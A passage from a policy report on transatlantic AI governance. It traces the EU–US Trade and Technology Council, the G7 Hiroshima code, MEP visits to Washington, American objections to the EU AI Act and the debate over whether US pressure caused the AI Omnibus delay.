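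Other fields seem to have been further behind. In October 2024, the European Commission's AI Office was still "seeking" cooperation on disaster response with nine American organisations, according to the Commission's *Artificial intelligence for Disaster Risk Management* (2024). They included the Forest Service, California's fire agency and USAID, the foreign aid agency the Trump administration has since closed.

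The European part of the work has continued. ECMWF's *DestinE digital twins contribute to assess health risks of urban heat* (2025) announced an EU-funded project to refine the resolution of heat forecasts from about 4.4 kilometres to about 200 metres. A Portuguese laboratory was to do the work, and the results were meant to feed into the EU–US partnership. In February 2026, OASC's *Harnessing AI for a Sustainable Urban Future* (2026), a set of slides for a city network's conference, still presented a wildfire and flood platform like the one in the AI Office's plans. It is unclear whether any American agency still takes part, and no jointly trained model is known.

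### The code that moved to the G7

The Luleå meeting is best remembered for Vestager's announcement to reporters that the EU and the United States would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI within weeks. The meeting's official AI text does not include this announcement. ChatGPT had been released six months earlier, and a voluntary code could have covered the years before the AI Act applied.

In their joint statement (White House, 2023), the ministers promised only to pay special attention to generative AI in their work on the Roadmap. They added that this would complement the Hiroshima process, which the G7 had begun that same month. The EU and all the G7 countries, including Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, could take part in that process. A separate transatlantic code would have addressed many of the same issues with the support of fewer governments.

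G7 leaders endorsed the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023. Under the code, which carries no legal penalties, organisations that develop advanced AI should test their systems before and after release, report publicly on capabilities and limits, protect models against theft and help users recognise AI-generated content.

No separate EU–US code seems to have appeared. At the TTC's last meeting, the ministers encouraged developers to apply the G7's Hiroshima code and mentioned no other code. It is unclear how much of the G7 text came from the transatlantic proposal, but the EU and the United States got a voluntary code within five months of Vestager's announcement.

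### Leuven and the silence afterwards

The sixth meeting took place in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. Its main new agreement on AI was a dialogue between two young institutions, the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. The Office, part of the Commission, would enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Institute, part of NIST, studied and tested advanced models but depended on developers' cooperation. In USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the ministers said the two bodies should use the dialogue to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. Trade press coverage from the Potomac Officers Club also mentioned a gathering of American and European scientists "in the coming months".

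The European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute began their dialogue in July 2024, when their directors, Lucilla Sioli and Elizabeth Kelly, met in Washington and discussed watermarks for AI-generated content, public computing infrastructure and weather modelling. In November both institutions joined an international network of AI safety institutes at its launch in San Francisco. It is unclear whether the two institutions held another bilateral session.

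The nature of the partnership changed in June 2025, when the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department also told it to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The Trump administration counts the AI Office, the center's intended partner, among these regulators.

The TTC faded, though no formal termination is known. At Leuven, the ministers planned to spend the rest of 2024 asking businesses and others about its future. By March 2025, it had missed at least one scheduled meeting, according to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM. PISM noted that one side would have to take a formal step to end the TTC, but expected the Trump administration to ignore the council instead. Two months later, a French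 think tank called the TTC "effectively dormant", as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Can Still Seek Export Control Cooperation With US Despite 'Dormant' TTC* (2025).

The trade framework that the EU and the United States announced on 21 August 2025 did not replace the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). Its provisions on AI mainly concern purchases and security. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work with Washington on keeping sensitive technology away from "destinations of concern". The two sides also committed to address unjustified digital trade barriers, but they set up no group on AI terms, testing or risks. The laws that followed concern tariffs. The Council of the EU adopted two regulations in June 2026 to carry out the EU's reductions. It is unclear whether any forum created in 2026 has taken over the TTC's work on AI.

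### Was dialogue enough?

Critics had complained about weak results well before the TTC lapsed. In *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, Jeanmaire (2023) considered the TTC an important platform but thought its non-binding nature limited its impact. Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024) called it "a policy of small steps". According to PISM, American doubts came from both parties. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, questioned whether the TTC served any purpose, and some Democrats found it inefficient.

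Defenders of the TTC can argue that it was not designed to make law. The ministers declared in Pittsburgh that their cooperation would not affect either side's freedom to regulate, and Europeans had wanted a channel for communication from the start. Csernatoni valued the TTC as a "socialising forum", even though its results were not always as concrete or fast as people expected. PISM judged the TTC's successes limited but found that it had significantly improved the exchange of information and brought the two sides closer on AI terminology.

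The reply is persuasive on binding force, because other parts of the TTC achieved practical results without it. Officials regularly exchanged information on export licences for Russia, and engineers on both sides supported a common standard for charging electric lorries. The two sides wanted the same outcome in those cases, but on AI, the EU was finishing a law whose central duties the US government considered excessive.

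The TTC's AI work also fell short of its own voluntary plans. The public collection of measurement tools and the list of known risks required only that officials keep working on them, not a treaty, a vote in Congress or a change to the AI Act. After Leuven, ministers had no further meeting at which to ask for the results.

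## European visits to the United States and the dispute over the AI Act

From 2021, MEPs travelled to Washington without waiting for the ministers to give them a part in the talks. At first they went to explain the AI rules they were preparing. After Donald Trump returned to office, they went mostly to defend those rules.

### The AI committee's trip

In 2020 the Parliament set up AIDA, its Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, to study AI's effects on the European economy and other countries' approaches to AI. Six of its members, led by the committee's chair, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, visited Washington from 1 to 4 November 2021. It is unclear who the other five were or which members of Congress received them.

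The delegation discussed the new Trade and Technology Council (TTC), transatlantic data flows and the use of AI by US federal agencies, according to a Parliament notice republished by IEU Monitoring. In Mangin's report, *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human-centric regulation*, Tudorache said the MEPs had focused on "identifying areas of potential regulatory convergence", but the report names no such area. He was more definite about technical standards in Table.Media's *AIDA chairman sees opportunities in TTC for common AI standards* (2021), where he described common AI standards as a central part of the TTC's work, even though the two sides set standards differently.

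Successive versions of AIDA's final report give some idea of what the trip changed. The European Parliament's official draft, dated 2 November 2021, calls only for a general technology alliance with like-minded partners, but a length limit had forced the rapporteur, Axel Voss, to leave out many recommendations. The complete draft from the European Parliament (2021), available a week later, welcomes the TTC and proposes a transatlantic working group on AI with members from government, business and civil society. The final text, the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), keeps the working group, adds standards organisations to it, and calls for an "interparliamentary dimension" to the TTC that would involve the US Congress.

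That last request matches what the delegation had called for in Washington, but the idea was older. Tudorache had asked for it on 30 September 2021, in his reaction to the TTC's first meeting, published by IEU Monitoring, and the co-chairs of the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue had done so in July. One co-chair, Radosław Sikorski, sat on AIDA and voted for its report. The trip therefore probably strengthened an existing demand. The full European Parliament adopted the text on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, but the ministers never included the legislators.

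### The rapporteurs and Congress

Tudorache later negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament alongside Brando Benifei. Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023) describes an early call Tudorache made to Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat with a doctorate in mathematics, to learn how American policymakers saw AI's effects on workers, industry and society. McNerney had proposed a bill to bring AI expertise into government agencies in 2018, the year before Tudorache entered the Parliament, and the House passed a version of it in 2020.

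On 21 September 2022, MEP Dragos Tudorache discussed the AI Act with American businesses in Washington. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's invitation, *Roundtable on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act with MEP Dragos Tudorache* (2022), listed enforcement, possible friction with the United States and further chances for companies to contribute as planned topics. The meeting was off the record, so it is unclear what the companies asked for.

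A year later he returned to meet members of Congress working on AI and officials at the White House and the State Department. He told Axios (*An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington*, 2023) that people in Congress had not always understood him on his first visits, but that he now saw "a driving energy" there. In his view, the Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, was having the conversations Europeans had held three years earlier.

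Schumer had recently said that the EU had moved too fast. Tudorache disagreed and expected the United States to adopt similar rules, though perhaps sector by sector. He also thought the White House's voluntary commitments from AI companies would not be enough, because the EU had once relied on a voluntary code against online misinformation and found that it achieved nothing. George Washington University's *Europe's AI Act Draws Attention to Congress' Timeline for Action* (2023) described renewed urgency among members of Congress from both parties when the EU reached its deal that December. Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal law on AI since then.

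Benifei's best-documented contacts with Congress came after the Act was finished, when he chaired the Parliament's US delegation. Besides his trips in April 2025 and March 2026, he visited Washington in September 2025 and spoke to RegulatingAI, an American group that hosts discussions on AI policy, at the Parliament's liaison office. According to RegulatingAI (2025), he defended the Act as a set of rules for products entering the European market and accepted that it "regulates the developers everywhere in the world". He also said he was happy for Europe to be "less competitive on something" if that protected its values. It is unclear whether he met any members of Congress on that trip.

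No US bill is known to have resulted from either rapporteur's visits, and no provision of the AI Act can be traced to them. The closest thing to a borrowing from the US is the Act's use of computing power to identify the most powerful models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and six weeks later the EU negotiators settled on 10^25. If the negotiators did take the method from the order, they did not need the visits to learn of it, because the order was public.

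### Contacts with AI companies

The EU opened an office in San Francisco on 1 September 2022, under the authority of its delegation in Washington. Its first head was Gerard de Graaf, a Commission official who had worked on the EU's new laws for online platforms. His job was to explain European digital policy to technology companies and keep Brussels informed about the companies' policies. The office represents the EU's diplomats and the Commission, not the Parliament, and it does not enforce the AI Act. It is unclear who runs the office now and how much of its work concerns AI. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, also visited San Francisco in June 2023 and met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while the Act was still under negotiation.

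MEPs have also travelled to California. The Parliament's trade committee held about a dozen meetings there in three days, according to its mission report (European Parliament). Its members toured Tesla's factory in Fremont and met Apple vice-presidents in Cupertino. Both companies develop AI, but neither makes the leading general-purpose models. No MEP delegation is known to have visited OpenAI or Anthropic.

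Technology companies could also lobby MEPs outside these visits. Tudorache told Axios that the Parliament had consulted technology companies, campaigners and academics for nine months, and that Big Tech had "tried to muscle in with their own vision". He said this did not stop MEPs from regulating the models behind generative AI. He was describing his own firmness as a negotiator, but the Parliament did add duties for those models in June 2023.

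The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, has organised broader visits. On a tour of Washington, apparently in spring 2024, MEPs met Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Deirdre Mulligan, the deputy US chief technology officer, according to the fund's *Tech Policy in Transition*. In May, apparently in 2026, the fund took ten MEPs to Washington, northern Virginia and Boston for a week. They met federal and state policymakers, entrepreneurs, researchers and campaigners, and focused on AI safety, data centres and AI in the public interest.

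The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* sets out the organisers' conclusions from the tour. They thought Europe's start-ups suffered more from scarce venture capital and a fragmented single market than from EU technology law. They also pointed to government support for American innovation, such as Massachusetts' funding for AI in the life sciences. The tour gave MEPs a wider range of contacts, including state officials, than a meeting with a House delegation would, but it is unclear whether any MEPs acted on the organisers' conclusions.

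### What the United States objects to

American officials criticised the AI Act before Trump returned to office. The Biden administration warned that some duties for general-purpose models might be impossible to meet. A State Department analysis, reported by Bloomberg in October 2023, also argued that the Parliament's version used vague terms and would favour the largest companies, which could best afford to comply.

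Under Trump, the criticism became louder and more general. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued that building, not "hand-wringing about safety", would decide who wins in AI, as reported in the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, but the European laws he criticised by name were the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which both predate the AI Act.

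American complaints often run these laws together, although they regulate different things.

| EU law | What it covers | Main American complaint |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI systems and general-purpose models | It burdens developers and slows innovation |
| Digital Services Act | Illegal content and other risks on online platforms | It censors speech |
| Digital Markets Act | Competition duties for the largest platforms | It singles out American companies |
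| GDPR | Personal data | It is costly, especially for small firms |

The tariff threats mostly concerned platforms. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits against countries with digital taxes, digital services laws or digital market rules, which he said discriminated against American technology. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* also names the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act as targets of US pressure. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen replied in her annual address to the Parliament that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations."

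Congress focused on the same two laws. In February 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, questioned the Commission about the Digital Markets Act and subpoenaed technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about content moderation. Seven MEPs from the Parliament's internal market committee met Jordan in Washington that week. They also met the US Chamber of Commerce and a think tank, according to Stieffatre's *Several MEPs in Washington to defend European regulation in face of attacks*.

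The leader of that delegation, the German Green Anna Cavazzini, called the talks "constructive" and said the Americans were open to understanding the Digital Markets Act better. But she complained of "aggressive communication by US lawmakers and the Trump administration", according to Eunews. AI came up mainly in European complaints about the United States. Cavazzini called the removal of American AI safeguards "very worrisome".

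The most direct official objection to the AI Act came in April 2025, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing its draft code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It is unclear what Ambassador Andrew Puzder told MEPs about AI in January 2026, because the European Parliament's short summary of their exchange omits both sides' arguments.

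### The arguments and the European replies

Gross reports in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of overzealous regulation by both the EU and California at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025. Thierer said that copying the EU's approach would make the United States lose its lead in AI.

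Critics say the Act is costly because developers must produce technical documents and summaries of training data for officials to review. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Gross that American AI companies say they already do much of what the Act requires, at least to some extent. The main change would be having to convince a regulator. The companies' behaviour suggests that most of them can accept this: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025, although Meta refused. The State Department's concern about small firms is more justified for high-risk systems, where a start-up selling hiring software has to keep records and manage risks just as a large company does. MEPs have partly conceded this point by backing relief for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger ones.

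Thierer's argument about innovation has a timing problem, because Europe had fallen behind long before any of the Act applied. When he spoke, only its bans and a few general provisions had applied, for less than four months. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the same hearing that it was "false and disingenuous" to blame EU technology rules for Europe's small number of major tech firms. She pointed instead to American research funding, lenient bankruptcy laws and tolerance for risk.

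Peter Salib of the University of Houston took a position between them. He agreed that the Act was too new to have done much damage, but he saw it as part of a long-standing European preference for privacy and transparency that "does seem to have serious costs". That seems right, so Europeans cannot answer the objection just by pointing to the Act's start dates. Companies also base investment decisions on rules they expect.

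Jeff Le, a technology policy consultant, said lawmakers from both parties told him they did not want another country's laws deciding American rules. Benifei replies that the Act sets conditions for entering the EU market and applies them equally to developers in Europe, China, Japan and the United States. Product rules normally work this way. A foreign carmaker, for example, has to meet American safety standards to sell in America. But a general-purpose model is harder to adapt for one market than a car is. If a developer trains one model for the whole world, European requirements can affect the model Americans use.

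The charge of discrimination is weakest against the AI Act. The Act's duties depend on what a system does or how much computing power its developer used, and they apply to European companies such as Mistral. American firms bear much of the burden because they build most of the leading models. The charge is more plausible against the Digital Markets Act, since six of the seven companies the Commission had designated by 2024 were American and the other was China's ByteDance. Cavazzini reported, however, that smaller American firms said they benefited from that law. She weakened her case by saying that Europe would not change its rules "to appease American 'Big Tech' oligopolies", which critics can quote as evidence that the EU has particular companies in mind.

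### Did American pressure cause the AI Omnibus?

Two months after von der Leyen defended European rules, the Commission proposed loosening some of them. Its proposals included the AI Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The timing made this look like a concession to Trump. There is some evidence that it was, as the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission had discussed changes to the Act with his administration. Companies also pushed for changes. Amnesty International, in an analysis summarised by the Future of Life Institute, blamed Big Tech lobbying and put Amazon's annual lobbying budget at €7 million.

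But European companies also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had criticised EU technology regulation in his 2024 report on competitiveness, published before Trump's election. AIDA had asked for lighter reporting duties for small AI firms in 2022, in the same report in which it asked for Congress to be involved in the TTC.

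There was also a practical reason for the delay, as the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies would use to show that their high-risk systems comply. Without the delay, a maker of medical devices, for example, would have had to follow rules whose technical details did not yet exist. The Parliament gave the need for standards and guidance as its reason for postponing the rules.

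American pressure is an even weaker explanation for the content of the Omnibus. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American AI companies, took effect on time, as did the Commission's powers to enforce them. The postponed rules affect many European manufacturers and employers. The Commission's wider package left alone the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the laws Washington had attacked most, although it proposed loosening parts of the GDPR. MEPs gave providers more time to watermark AI-generated content, which helps American chatbot makers, but they also wanted to ban "nudifier" systems, which create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

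The Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The majority, about nine in ten of those voting, was far larger than the groups sympathetic to Trump could supply. Some MEPs may have had several reasons for wanting a delay, including American pressure, but European industry and the missing standards would probably have led to one anyway. Trump's threats may have made the Commission move faster or go further, and the private talks reported by the Financial Times are the best reason not to rule that out.

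### Americans who disagree

Not all Americans, or even all Republicans, share the administration's position on AI. The German Marshall Fund notes that while the White House demands that companies be free to innovate, a group led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wants mandatory testing and government approval before companies deploy potentially dangerous models. That would be stricter than the AI Act, which does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. Democrats are divided too. The governors of Michigan and Pennsylvania seek AI investment, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for moratoriums on data centres.

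Trahan's position at the May 2025 hearing was closer to that of the MEPs. She thought the United States would be wise to study how the EU protects consumers online, and that Europe could learn from American innovation policy. Salib considered a law like the AI Act too comprehensive for the United States and preferred the states' case-by-case approach.

Three US state legislators visited Paris and Brussels in December 2025: Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, and two Democrats, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Michael Moore of Massachusetts. They arrived in Brussels three days after the Trump administration accused Europe of "regulatory suffocation" in a new security strategy. According to the German Marshall Fund, which organised the trip, the visitors were interested in new AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Their talks changed their impression that Europe cared only about heavy regulation,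 partly because many EU officials said they supported simplifying the rules.

The German Marshall Fund recommended a regular dialogue among EU, national and US state legislators, starting with children's safety and the uses of AI that both sides would prohibit. Elsewhere, it advised Europeans to present such work as action on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or child protection, because "AI safety" has become a divisive term in Washington. Europeans can find willing partners from both parties in the states. The fund counted nine state bills on transparency by AI developers, of which Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. These bills are based mainly on each other. The bill in Utah, Fiefia's state, draws on the laws of California and New York and adds a duty to publish child protection plans.
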